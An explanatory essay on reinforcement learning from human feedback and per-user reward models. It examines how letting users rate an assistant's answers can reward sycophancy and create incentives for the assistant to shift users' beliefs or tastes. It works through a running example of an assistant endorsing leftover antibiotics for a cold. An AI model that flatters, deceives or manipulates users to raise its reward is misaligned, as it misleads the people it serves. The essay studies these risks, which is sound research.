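# Per-user reward models and the loss of the separate rater

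## Who rates and who is influenced in ordinary feedback training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn a language model that only continues text into a helpful assistant. Human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and its predictions serve as the reward for further training the language model. The raters, mostly paid contractors, are not the people who later talk to the assistant, so the assistant gets no reward from a user for shifting that user's beliefs or tastes.

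Personalized training changes this by using a per-user reward model, whose scores depend on which individual the assistant is serving. That individual may both supply the judgments and be affected by the answers. The risk depends on what the ordinary arrangement protected, which is less than the phrase "outside raters" suggests.

### From choices to scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method into modern machine learning, using simulated robots and Atari games instead of text. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good backflip, but anyone can recognize one, so a contractor watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. Asking a person about every move would have cost far too much, so the researchers trained a network to predict the contractor's picks and used its predictions to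 train the robot. Human feedback covered less than 1% of what the robot did.

With assistants, answers take the place of clips. The reward model has to turn a pile of picks into a number for each answer, and the usual tool is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it in two steps. Give every answer a positive strength p, and let the chance that a rater prefers A to B be A's share of their combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Then write each strength as e raised to a score r, which may be any number, positive or negative. After a little algebra only the difference between the scores is left:

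P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater picks either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to that of another answer to the same prompt. The scores record what raters tend to pick, so they reflect truth to the extent that raters favor true answers.

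The last stage adjusts the policy, the language model that writes the answers, to score well while staying close to where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity to maximize as

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and a larger β means a harder push toward reward. The tether is there because a reward model is a reliable guide only to answers like those it learned from. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one of the two models and scored it with both. Up to about 150,000 training samples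 the scores agreed. After that the model used for training went on awarding higher marks than the other one did.

The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a person with a cold writes that some leftover antibiotics should clear it up, and asks how to take them. One possible answer gives a schedule, while another explains that antibiotics do nothing against the viruses that cause colds. If raters choose the correction four times in five, its score is higher by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4 points. With β set to 1, training multiplies the odds of a correction by four, so a model that began by correcting half the time ends up correcting 80% of the time. If raters instead choose the schedule four times in five, the model ends up correcting 20% of the time. Real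 training only approximates this result, but the direction of the change depends entirely on who the raters are and what they prefer.

### Three roles and who filled them

Feedback training involves a prompt author, a rater who rates the answers, and a deployed user who talks to the finished model. The same person can fill more than one of these roles, and the two best-documented early systems divided them differently.

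OpenAI's InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions on a public test page, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Contractors also wrote some, because few people were sending GPT-3 instruction-like prompts at first. About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test rated the answers. A contractor ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, and was told to infer what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this inference could be wrong, since the contractors had not written the customers' prompts and could not see where an answer would be used. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers also influenced the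 ratings by writing the rating instructions and settling edge cases in a shared chat room.

In InstructGPT, the rater was usually neither the person who wrote the prompt nor the eventual user. Prompt writers and users overlapped, since both were OpenAI's customers, but customers did not rate the responses.

Anthropic collected its early helpfulness data differently. A crowdworker opened a conversation on any topic, asked for help or advice, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, and continued from there. The person who asked the question also judged the answer, an arrangement known as author-coupled rating. Later descriptions are sometimes unclear about this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) say that the crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests, but according to Bai and colleagues, the workers actually had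 written them. When Anthropic picked out its regular workers, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. The crowdworkers lacked a user's stake in the outcome. Some of them presumably wanted the advice they asked for, but they were also being paid to think of things to ask.

Both projects therefore normally kept raters separate from deployed users, though not from prompt authors. Jin, Xu and colleagues, in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (September 2025), still described assistant training as relying mainly on expert annotation gathered outside natural conversation. They consider this a defect because annotators' habits of judgment stand in for what real users want over the long run. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give further reasons to collect feedback directly from users: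 a thumbs-up costs the developer nothing, satisfied users are good for business, and individual feedback lets the assistant adapt to each user. Developers who drop the separate rater therefore have reasons unrelated to manipulation.

### When influencing a person pays

Williams and colleagues describe a general worry that a system trained to maximize a reward has an incentive to influence the source of that reward. Whether the system has an incentive to influence a particular person depends on three conditions.

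The influenced person's rating must be the reward, either directly or through a reward model fitted to it. The person must give the rating after being influenced, since later influence cannot improve a rating already given. The rating must also be used in training. A company that collects thumbs-ups only for a sales chart loosely meets the first two conditions, but its model learns nothing from those ratings.

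When all three conditions hold, there is an influence incentive, because changing the person's beliefs, tastes or mood raises the reward that the person later gives. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader formal definition. It uses "cognitive state" for everything that affects a person's evaluations, and its baseline is how that state would develop if the system did nothing. An objective creates incentives for influence if every policy that is optimal under it makes the state develop differently from this baseline. This definition also covers cases where changing the person would not lead them to give higher ratings. For example, a system whose reward is fixed by the person's initial evaluations may have to change the person to fulfill an ambition they had at the start. The three conditions cover only the narrower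 case in which the system gets more reward because the person's judgment has changed.

A separate rater removes the first condition for users of the deployed assistant. Suppose the assistant persuades the person with the cold to trust leftover antibiotics, and the person is delighted. The person may still be misled, but their delight does not increase the assistant's reward in training, because the reward model learned from other people's choices.

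All three conditions still hold for the rater, however. A contractor reads an answer before judging it, and the judgment becomes reward. Carroll and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF can therefore teach a model to win over the rater within a single answer, by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward information. The opportunity is limited. In InstructGPT's training, each episode ended after the policy received one prompt, wrote one answer and collected its reward, so the policy could gain only from influence that affected the rating of that same answer.

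Anthropic's procedure left slightly more room for models to influence their raters. For about five weeks, Anthropic retrained its models roughly weekly and sent the new versions back to the crowdworkers, who were then rating models shaped by their own pool's earlier choices. If the models had changed those workers' tastes, the change would have entered the next round's data. Within any one round, though, the policy trained against a fixed reward model, so no answer earned credit for what a worker might come to prefer the following week. Any drift in tastes would have been a side effect rather than a goal of the training.

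### Self-agreement and influence incentives

When one person fills all three roles, two things can go wrong. They work differently and need different remedies, though people tend to discuss them together as the assistant "telling users what they want to hear".

Shapira and colleagues use "self-agreement" to mean a rater's tendency to prefer answers that match the rater's own belief. If the person with the cold does the rating and already believes in the antibiotics, they will probably find the schedule helpful and the correction beside the point. If they pick the schedule four times in five, then by the arithmetic above, training takes the model from correcting them half the time to correcting them a fifth of the time. The person has not changed. They held the mistaken belief before they saw any answers, and training on their ratings made the model more likely to go along with it.

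An incentive to influence the user depends on the user changing. Suppose a user initially wants careful medical answers with caveats and rates them well. Such answers are hard to write and easy to mark down when they disappoint. If weeks of breezy reassurance lead the user to prefer it, later ratings go up and the assistant's job becomes easier. Training on those later ratings can therefore reward the assistant for changing the user's preferences. The early ratings may be sound, but the later ones are a problem because the assistant's own conduct affected them.

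Freezing the ratings before deployment addresses only one of the two problems. It removes any reward for changing the user's verdict, because later verdicts don't count. It does nothing about self-agreement and may make it worse, since any misconceptions the person held when rating stay in the reward. The two problems also require different evidence. Self-agreement should show up in a single batch of ratings when researchers compare people's judgments of answers to their own prompts with other people's judgments of the same answers. To detect influence, researchers have to follow a real or simulated person over time.

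Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled rating produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than independent rating. Sycophancy here means agreement or validation that the facts or the situation do not warrant. They have a good reason to expect this, since an independent rater is less likely to share the author's particular misconception. But their experiments test other parts of their theory and do not compare the two ways of collecting ratings.

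### What a separate rater lets through

Even when the rater is never the person who wrote the prompt, ratings can still reward agreement with the rater's own beliefs. A widespread misconception will be widespread among contractors too, and those who hold it will favor replies that agree with it, just as the person who wrote the prompt would. Raters also can't be relied on to look things up. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

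A rater can also reward agreement without sharing the belief. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an outsider may see an answer that sides with the prompt's author as more supportive, or as sparing the author embarrassment. The job probably encourages this. InstructGPT's contractors had to infer what the author wanted, and OpenAI's instructions during training put helpfulness to the user ahead of other aims when they conflicted. A conscientious contractor who reads the question about antibiotics might reasonably conclude that the author wants a schedule. The same instructions also asked raters to consider truthfulness, which gave them some reason not to reward agreement with a false belief.

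It is harder to say how strong this effect is in practice. In a much-cited study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer won. But the "user" in that dataset was the rater, so the finding is as compatible with raters favoring answers that agree with them as with raters deferring to somebody else. They also addressed the question more directly by looking at how people choose between a well-written answer that confirms a user's mistake and one that corrects it. People tended to choose the correction, but not reliably. More recently, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the general preference for agreement is weak and varies across datasets and rating procedures.

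Some of a model's agreement with users may not come from raters' tastes. InstructGPT's raters were separate from its users, yet the model still sometimes accepted false premises in questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because few of their training prompts contained false premises, so raters could seldom reward a correction.

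## How a reward model is fitted to one person

In ordinary feedback training, the reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who will read it. When raters want different things, that score has to be a compromise. Researchers began fitting rewards to individuals mainly because of the people this compromise serves poorly.

### What a shared reward averages away

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) shows that when several people judge the same two answers, the best-fitting shared reward model predicts each answer's share of the vote. Suppose 80% of users belong to a group that picks the shorter answer nine times in ten, and the other 20% belong to a group that picks it one time in ten. The shared model then predicts that any user will pick the shorter answer with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. This is 16 percentage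 points too low for the majority and 64 points too high for the minority. Li and colleagues prove that the smaller group always gets the larger error, and that its error grows as the majority grows.

They call this majority voting. The name fits the next stage of training better than it fits the reward model. A prediction of 74% still reflects some disagreement, but a policy strongly optimized for reward will give nearly everyone the short answer.

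How much this matters depends on how much people disagree. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement in three datasets before comparing methods. TL;DR consists of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people rated. Among the five people who rated the most pairs, at least one disagreed with the majority on 49% of the pairs, yet each matched the majority at least 81% of the time. The other two datasets use simulated users. In PersonalLLM, the users are eight existing reward models. One of them matched the majority only 33% of the time, so a random choice would suit that user better than the majority's choice. In P-SOUPS, the users were designed to have opposing preferences about expertise, detail and style, and they disagree on almost every pair.

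Li and colleagues accept that one common standard is reasonable for matters such as factuality and safety, but object to it for style and other subjective choices. The preference data doesn't separate the two. If the person with the cold prefers the antibiotic schedule to the correction, that preference is recorded in the same form as a preference for short answers, and a method that protects minority tastes will protect it too.

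### A model or a vector for each person

The most direct remedy is a separate reward model for each user u, which gives answer y to prompt x a score r_u(x, y). Developers fit it to that user's choices alone with the Bradley–Terry formula, so users share only the pretrained model from which every copy starts. Dong and colleagues found this approach the second most accurate of those they compared, but it also needs the most data. For an upper bound on how well any method could serve a new user, they used separate models each trained on about 100,000 comparisons. No real user will make that many comparisons, and each copy in their experiments had seven billion parameters.

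P-RLHF, the method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps one reward model and gives each user an embedding, a list of numbers that the model reads ahead of the text:

e(u) = e0 + o(u), with reward r(x, y, e(u))

The part e0 is the same for everybody, and o(u) is the user's own offset. Training adjusts the reward model, e0 and all the offsets together so as to minimize

α × (penalty using e(u)) + (1 − α) × (penalty using e0 alone)

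where both penalties are the usual Bradley–Terry ones. The second term makes the model predict choices without knowing who made them, which limits how much it can put down to individual quirks. That limit turned out to matter. Li and colleagues trained on TL;DR choices from ten raters, about 2,300 per rater. A shared model predicted 60.3% of these raters' held-out choices. With α at 1, so that only the personal term counted, the personalized model did worse, at 58.6%. With α at 0.5 it reached 61.7%. A newcomer gets e0 and therefore no personalization until somebody fits an offset.

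Li and colleagues suggest thinking of e0 as holding common standards such as factuality. But the formula does not confine those standards to e0, because an offset can raise or lower the score for any property of an answer, including whether it corrects a mistake.

Variational preference learning (VPL), also from 2024, handles new users by computing each user's numbers instead of storing them. One network, the encoder, turns a set of the user's past choices into a latent variable z, a compact summary of that person's taste. A second network, the decoder, uses z to score answers, so the reward is r(x, y, z). The encoder gives a range of plausible values for z because a few choices fit many different tastes. All users share both networks, and a new user only has to supply some choices, without further training.

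### Shared features with personal weights

LoRe and PReF, two methods from 2025, shrink the personal part to a handful of weights:

r_u(x, y) = w(u,1) × φ1(x, y) + … + w(u,K) × φK(x, y)

Each φ scores some aspect of the answer in the same way for everyone. Training finds these features from all users' choices together, so nobody has to choose them in advance. In LoRe the weights are never negative and add up to one, so each user is represented as a blend of K typical judges. PReF takes its approach from recommender systems, which predict what one customer will like from the ratings of many others. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives PReF's original form, which scores a pair of answers at once by applying the user's weights to the difference between the answers' features.

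Only the K weights have to be fitted for a new user, which takes far fewer choices. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LoRe on summaries using 50 comparisons from each new user.

With two features the fit is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose one feature is an answer's warmth and the other is how far it agrees with what the user has said. A user makes five choices, and each time the preferred answer is one point warmer and one point more agreeing than the other. The fit looks for the weights w1 and w2 that minimize

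5 × log(1 + e^(−(w1 + w2))) + (1/2)(w1² + w2²)

The first term is the Bradley–Terry penalty for the five choices. The second is a ridge penalty, a standard way to stop a few observations from producing extreme weights. Both terms treat the two features alike, so the weights are equal and solve w = 5 / (1 + e^(2w)), which gives w ≈ 0.82. If two new answers are equally warm, but one agrees with the user and the other corrects them, the agreeing answer scores 0.82 points higher, and the model predicts that the user will prefer it 69% of the time.

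The user has given no evidence for this. Someone who cares only about tone would have made the same five choices, and so would someone who wants only agreement. The choices constrain only the sum of the two weights, and the penalty divides that sum equally between them. More choices of the same kind make the problem worse. After fifty, each weight is about 1.68, and the predicted preference for the agreeing answer is 84%.

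A different kind of choice helps. If the original user once picks a warm correction over an equally clear case of cool agreement, the 69% falls to 62%. Five such picks bring the weight on agreement down to zero. But the user can only make these picks if they are shown such pairs, and there will be few in a dataset where the warm answers nearly always agree with the user.

Real features are learned and have no labels, so developers may not even notice that two properties have become tangled together.

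### Learning where to start

The ridge penalty pulls an unfamiliar user's weights toward zero, for want of anything better. Meta Reward Modeling, Cai and colleagues' own method, keeps the weighted sum, with only two features, and learns a better starting point from other users. Training has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the method takes a tenth of one user's training choices and moves the weights a single step downhill from the common starting point w0:

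w(u) = w0 − a × (slope of the Bradley–Terry penalty at w0)

where a sets the size of the step. In the outer loop, it checks the adjusted weights against the other nine tenths of that user's choices, then changes w0 and the shared features so that the same single step would have worked better. Users whom the model still predicts badly count for more in this outer correction, which discourages it from serving only the easy majority. A newcomer then gets the same treatment, starting from w0 and using whatever choices they have made.

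For the user with five ambiguous choices, the step adds the same amount to both weights, because the choices bear equally on warmth and agreement. Any difference between the weights must come from w0, which reflects other people's ratings. The unfounded 69% would fall somewhat if those people welcome corrections and rise if they like agreement. With little data per person, a per-user reward model therefore still depends heavily on outside raters.

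Another method in this family, group preference optimization (GPO), trains a network across many users to predict a person's choices directly from a few examples. Dong and colleagues found that with 30 to 300 comparisons from a new simulated user, GPO performed almost as well as the separate models trained on about 100,000. Reusing the reward model of the most similar existing user worked barely better than a shared model.

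### Past choices as context

The approach that takes the fewest resources leaves the reward model's weights unchanged. Developers paste the user's past comparisons, H(u), into the model's input, with each answer marked as chosen or rejected, and the model computes a score r(x, y | H(u)). All users share the same model, and a few comparisons are enough to start.

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether models trained in this way use the labels that show which answers a user chose and rejected. They gave the models four past choices from a simulated user, then swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in some of them without changing the text of the answers. They kept only the swaps that made the history describe someone who would want the opposite of what the original user wanted. A model that understood the history should have reversed its prediction.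 On average, 85.95% of the initially correct predictions did not change.

On one dataset, including the user's history raised a model's accuracy on the training examples from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new examples reached only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect the model relied on shortcuts, such as picking up on which questions the user had asked before. They also tried an explicit instruction to attend to the marks, which helped slightly on one dataset and lowered accuracy on the other.

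Their remedy, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), writes the choices into the model instead of leaving it to interpret them. For each past pair, let k⁺ and k⁻ be the lists of numbers that represent the chosen and rejected answers inside one layer of the model, and let v be a direction that the model associates with high reward. The method changes one of that layer's weight matrices from the shared W0 to

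W(u) = W0 + η × [sum over past pairs of v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ]

where η sets the strength of the change. This takes a single pass through the model, with no retraining, and everything apart from W(u) remains shared. In a simplified one-layer analysis, a new answer gains score to the extent that its representation resembles the chosen answers more than the rejected ones. Swapping all the marks flips the sign of every term, so the personal adjustment reverses exactly. When Wang and colleagues repeated the swapping test, about 78% of predictions changed, compared with 14% before.

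This restores the link between the marks and the score, but it can't add information missing from the marks. If the chosen answers were warmer and also agreed more with the person, a new answer that agrees will score higher because it resembles them in that respect, as it did in the five-choice fit.

### Reasoning from samples of writing

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one to three samples of the person's own writing instead of past choices. Its reward model takes a prompt x, a writing sample s and two candidate answers. It writes out a comparison of the candidates' styles, then gives each candidate y a score r(x, y, s). None of the model's weights are specific to the person.

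The model first learns to imitate worked comparisons that a larger model wrote for about 17,200 pairs. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for scoring the right candidate higher, 0 for failing to do so, and −1 for an output in the wrong format. The seven-billion-parameter version picked the right candidate about 94% of the time for authors absent from training, compared with 76–78% for the model it started from, and 92% of the time for kinds of writing absent from training, such as blogs and chat logs. A general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters and no special training did about as well, so greater size can substitute for much of this training.

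These scores are far higher than those of the other methods because the task is different, with the "right" candidate being the one in the author's own style. How people write is only a rough guide to what they want to read, since someone who writes rambling emails may well prefer short answers. An essay also contains its author's opinions, so a score for resemblance could easily reward an answer for sharing them. That might not be a fault here, since Li and colleagues include opinions on controversial topics, alongside conciseness and humor, among the personal differences an assistant should fit.

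### How well the fits predict people's choices

The usual test is to hide some of a user's choices during fitting, then count how often the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. Guessing gets 50%. The table compares shared and personalized models from several experiments. PRISM contains conversations in which real people rated chatbots' answers. The PReF result on PRISM comes from Rezk and colleagues, who reran PReF themselves. UF-P-2 has just two kinds of simulated user, one who wants the more helpful answer and one who wants the more honest one.

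| Method and dataset | Users | Shared model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF on TL;DR | 10 real raters | 60.3% | 61.7% |
| Meta Reward Modeling on TL;DR | 40 real raters | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling on PRISM | 1,287 real participants | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| PReF on PRISM | 139 real participants | 64.5% | 62.7% |
| P-TTT on UF-P-2 | 2 simulated types | 49.9% | 75.4% |
| P-TTT on PersonalLLM | 120 simulated users | 48.8% | 61.3% |

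Personalization helps a lot when researchers simulate users who disagree. With real people, it improves results by about a percentage point or makes them worse. (Cai and colleagues' headline figures, 69.6% and 65.3%, are slightly higher, but they come from a newer underlying model than the one used for the shared baseline.) Real raters have more in common than simulated ones, sometimes contradict themselves, and each provide few choices.

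Dong and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared eight methods on their three datasets. P-RLHF's embedding approach performed best, beating separate models by up to 6%. Where users strongly disagreed, the gap between the methods reached 36%. On TL;DR, the only one of the three datasets with human raters, nearly all the methods performed alike.

Averages can also hide poor results for the people personalization was supposed to help. In one of Cai and colleagues' PRISM runs, Meta Reward Modeling predicted only 38% of choices for the worst-served tenth of users, which is worse than guessing. Some of that is chance, since each participant had only a few test conversations and some users will always rank last. The competing methods did even worse for their own worst-served tenth.

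*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) introduces a harder test. It starts from 2,830 questions from real users, each with a list of points the asker wanted covered. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to cover the points and another to avoid them. Human checkers rated both kinds of answer as accurate and helpful, though those that avoided the points scored somewhat lower on both. On the asker's own points, the answers written to cover them averaged about 4.9 out of 5, and the others about 1.5.

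The best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash again, chose correctly 75.94% of the time in its best subject area. Ma and colleagues had withheld the user's history in that run, so the figure measures how accurate a good general judge can be by predicting what people usually want, rather than the limit of what personalized reward models can do. When they gave general reward models the raw history, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often rose slightly above the starting level, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely wishes. The models designed for personalization mostly scored lower than Gemini, but the test suited them poorly because it has one question per user and they had been trained on a different dataset.

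Gemini-3-Flash was right at least 97.8% of the time when given the asker's actual list. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the same model had written the answers from the same lists. Still, it suggests that finding out what a person wants is harder than judging answers once that is known.

### What the fit can overwrite

Dong and colleagues also tested whether fitting a reward model to one person weakens its other abilities. They took a model that already performed well on safety and reasoning, fitted it to individual users one at a time, and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with agreed winners. Fitting it to users from PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS improved its predictions of those users' choices but reduced its accuracy on safety and reasoning by as much as 20%. When it was fitted to TL;DR raters, that accuracy barely changed.

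The stable result on TL;DR is a reason to doubt that further training was enough to cause the damage. The damage appeared on the two datasets where individual tastes differed most from the common ones, which is also where personalization could help most. Both datasets are synthetic, though, and the preferences in P-SOUPS conflict far more than those of any real population are likely to.

The test also covers only the reward model's choices between ready-made answers. Dong and colleagues did not train an assistant on these rewards, so it is unknown how much less safe its replies would become. RewardBench does not measure agreement with mistaken users, so the finding bears on sycophancy only indirectly. It shows that fitting a model to one person's choices can weaken standards that those choices never addressed, and a preference for correcting errors could weaken in the same way.

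### From ranking answers to writing them

A reward model is only useful if it leads to better answers, and Rezk and colleagues found that accuracy in ranking is a poor guide to that. They used each reward model to steer a language model as it wrote. At every step, the system took the likeliest next words and chose the one with the highest total of

log(probability of the word) + λ × (personal reward for the text so far)

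where λ sets how strongly the reward counts. They first checked whether this combined score still ranked users' preferred answers above the rejected ones. Methods that did well on the ordinary ranking test often did badly here. Across methods, the two orderings had a Kendall correlation of between 0.08 and 0.31 on TL;DR, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

They then built Pref-LaMP to compare what the steered models wrote with what the users themselves had written. The users are researchers, and the task is to title a paper from its abstract. Each title is scored by its word overlap with the author's real title. When a seven-billion-parameter language model was steered by a shared reward model that ranked 85% of pairs correctly, its titles scored 46.0. They also scored 46.0 with LoRe, which ranked only 66% correctly. A variant of LoRe matched the shared model's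 85%, but the titles scored 41.1. Without a reward model, they scored 45.5.

Scoring the titles with the reward models themselves would have hidden this. The shared model scored its own steered titles above the unsteered ones 99.9% of the time, but the real gain was only half a point. Developers who measure personalization by reward could therefore report near-perfect success while users see almost no difference.

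Ma and colleagues are more optimistic and say accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how well a reward model will guide an assistant. Their figures support this modestly. Across six general reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 drafts and 0.37 when it was used to train the model that wrote the answers. These correlations are higher than those for the older benchmarks they tried, but the reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy led to the second-best answers under both procedures.

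Rezk and colleagues tested only word-by-word steering, and paper titles reflect only a narrow part of anyone's preferences. With full training against a per-user reward, accurate ranking might lead more reliably to better writing. For now, they advise developers to skip the reward model and give the writing model some of the user's past choices. Given the most relevant examples, the seven-billion-parameter writing model scored 48.9 on titles, higher than every reward-based method.

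This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that models mostly ignore which past answers a user chose. Two differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues tested reward models with about one billion parameters or fewer, while in Rezk and colleagues' tests the examples clearly helped only text-generating models with three billion or more. A text-generating model can also benefit from examples by imitating the phrasing of the author's earlier titles, without inferring what the user prefers.

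## Who does the judging in each personalized design

Developers can use a personal reward to change a model's answers in four ways. They can train the policy on it, which changes the model's weights. They can sample several answers and show the user the highest-scoring one. They can add the reward to the model's word probabilities as it writes. Or they can drop the numerical reward and keep notes on what the user likes, which the model reads before it acts.

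Who supplied the judgments, and when, matters more than the method of personalization in determining whether a system could influence its own rater. A frozen per-user reward model uses judgments collected before the system began serving the person, while a refreshed one keeps adding judgments from someone who has already read the system's answers.

*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model fixed and trains a small reward network for one user. For each question, the system writes two answers in parallel, adding a weighted personal reward to each candidate word's probability, much like the word-by-word steering that Rezk and colleagues tested. The first answer always uses the highest-scoring word. The second adds a bonus for words whose appeal to the user is still uncertain, which makes the comparison more informative. The user picks an answer, and the system refits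 the network to all the choices so far. With GPT-4o standing in for the user, personalization scores climbed steeply over the first 20 choices and peaked between 40 and 60. Raising the reward's weight above 1 made the answers worse, because the system gave up coherence for reward. Developers can stop collecting choices at any point and freeze the network. Until they do, the network trains on choices from a user who has read the system's earlier answers.

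Two related designs limit what the user's judgments can change. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) fits a copy of the model to one user, then favors words that are more probable under the copy than under the original. This comparison serves as the reward, and it stays fixed once the copy is made. ID-TAP, the method in *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026), asks the user to choose between live answers, but the choices only select among a fixed set of candidate personas. It assumes that the user's preferences stay constant over a short session, and therefore that the answers don't change them.

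### Rewriting an answer after a complaint

Meta's Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI) changes the policy itself. Jin and colleagues started from WildChat, which contains more than a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o sort the users' messages. About 27% repeated a request with a correction or added detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, since satisfied users often leave without saying so. The first variant, User-Guided Rewrites, therefore learns from the corrections.

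In one design, a language model first reads one user's messages and writes a persona, a list of up to five points about how that user likes the assistant to respond. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model being trained, then rewrites an answer that drew a complaint so that it addresses the complaint. It is instructed to respect safety and ethical guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise. The rewrite and the original become a training pair, with the rewrite marked as better.

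Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. In the ideal solution described earlier, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr). Run in reverse, this relation recovers an answer's reward, up to a constant, from how far its probability has moved. DPO puts the recovered rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy directly. Jin and colleagues place the persona p in the model's input and maximize the average of

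log σ( b × [ log( π(y⁺ | x, p) / π₀(y⁺ | x, p) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x, p) / π₀(y⁻ | x, p) ) ] )

where x is the conversation so far, y⁺ the rewrite, y⁻ the original answer, π the policy, π₀ a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The constant b plays the part of 1/β, so a larger b holds the policy closer to its start. Before training both ratios are 1, and the formula gives the rewrite a 50% chance of being preferred. If training doubles the rewrite's probability and halves the original's, that chance rises to 80% with b at 1.

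Jin and colleagues assume that an answer rewritten to address a user's complaint would have satisfied that user, who never saw the rewrite. Suppose the person with the cold receives a correction and replies, "I didn't ask for a lecture, just the dose." Unless the safety instruction prevents it, the rewrite will contain a dosing schedule, and training on the pair of answers will teach the model to prefer schedules for people with that persona.

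A second judge, a reward model that has read the persona, can still block a pair built from the user's complaint. It scores both versions, and the researchers discard any rewrite that scores below the original. They also drop pairs that fail other quality tests. The method gained 23.4 points in the evaluation of personalized answers with this filtering and 2.5 without it.

The users had also been talking to ChatGPT, not to the model being trained. To avoid training on OpenAI's output, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama reconstruct the assistant's side from the surrounding context. A complaint in the data is therefore a reaction to ChatGPT's answer but is paired with one from Llama. The trained model had not influenced the users it learned from, though ChatGPT may have.

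### Ranking 64 answers against a summary of the user

The second variant, User-Based Rewards, covers the many requests that draw no complaint. The policy generates 64 answers to a request, and Athene-RM-8B, a general-purpose reward model, scores each one given the conversation and the persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become y⁺ and y⁻ in the same objective.

The policy keeps generating new answers as it changes, and Jin and colleagues call this online training. But the user takes no part in it and never reads any of the 64 answers. One model judges them by estimating whether the user would approve, based on another model's summary of what the user once wrote.

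The user's mood can't directly affect the reward, but Athene's guess can still reproduce a taste for agreement if the summary contains one, such as "prefers encouragement and dislikes being second-guessed". Athene's general tendencies also affect the reward, because nobody fitted it to the individual. The only personal input is the few lines of text it reads.

### What RLHI gained

To test both variants, Jin and colleagues took 100 WildChat users, held out each one's last five conversations, and had OpenAI's o3 compare new answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Untrained Llama won 32.5% of the overall comparisons. With the persona in the prompt, User-Guided Rewrites won 54.9% and User-Based Rewards won 52.5%. On personalization alone, Llama won 38.2%, User-Guided Rewrites 62.5%, and User-Based Rewards 62.3%.

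In a control run, the reward model ranked answers without the persona. The trained policy won 47.9% overall, against 51.3% for User-Based Rewards under the same conditions, so about four fifths of the overall gain came from ordinary reward training. Adding the persona raised the personalization score more, from 52.7% to 61.0%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests instruction-following without a particular user, the two runs scored almost the same, at 77.0% and 77.9%.

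These evaluations use a separate rater again. o3 judged personalization after summarizing each user's history with the same prompt that produced the personas in training, so the test measures whether a second model's guess about the user agrees with the first's. Ten people also judged 50 randomly sampled turns each on behalf of the original users, and preferred the trained models to Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. The original users never judged the new answers. The tests also didn't measure whether the trained models agreed more with users who were wrong.

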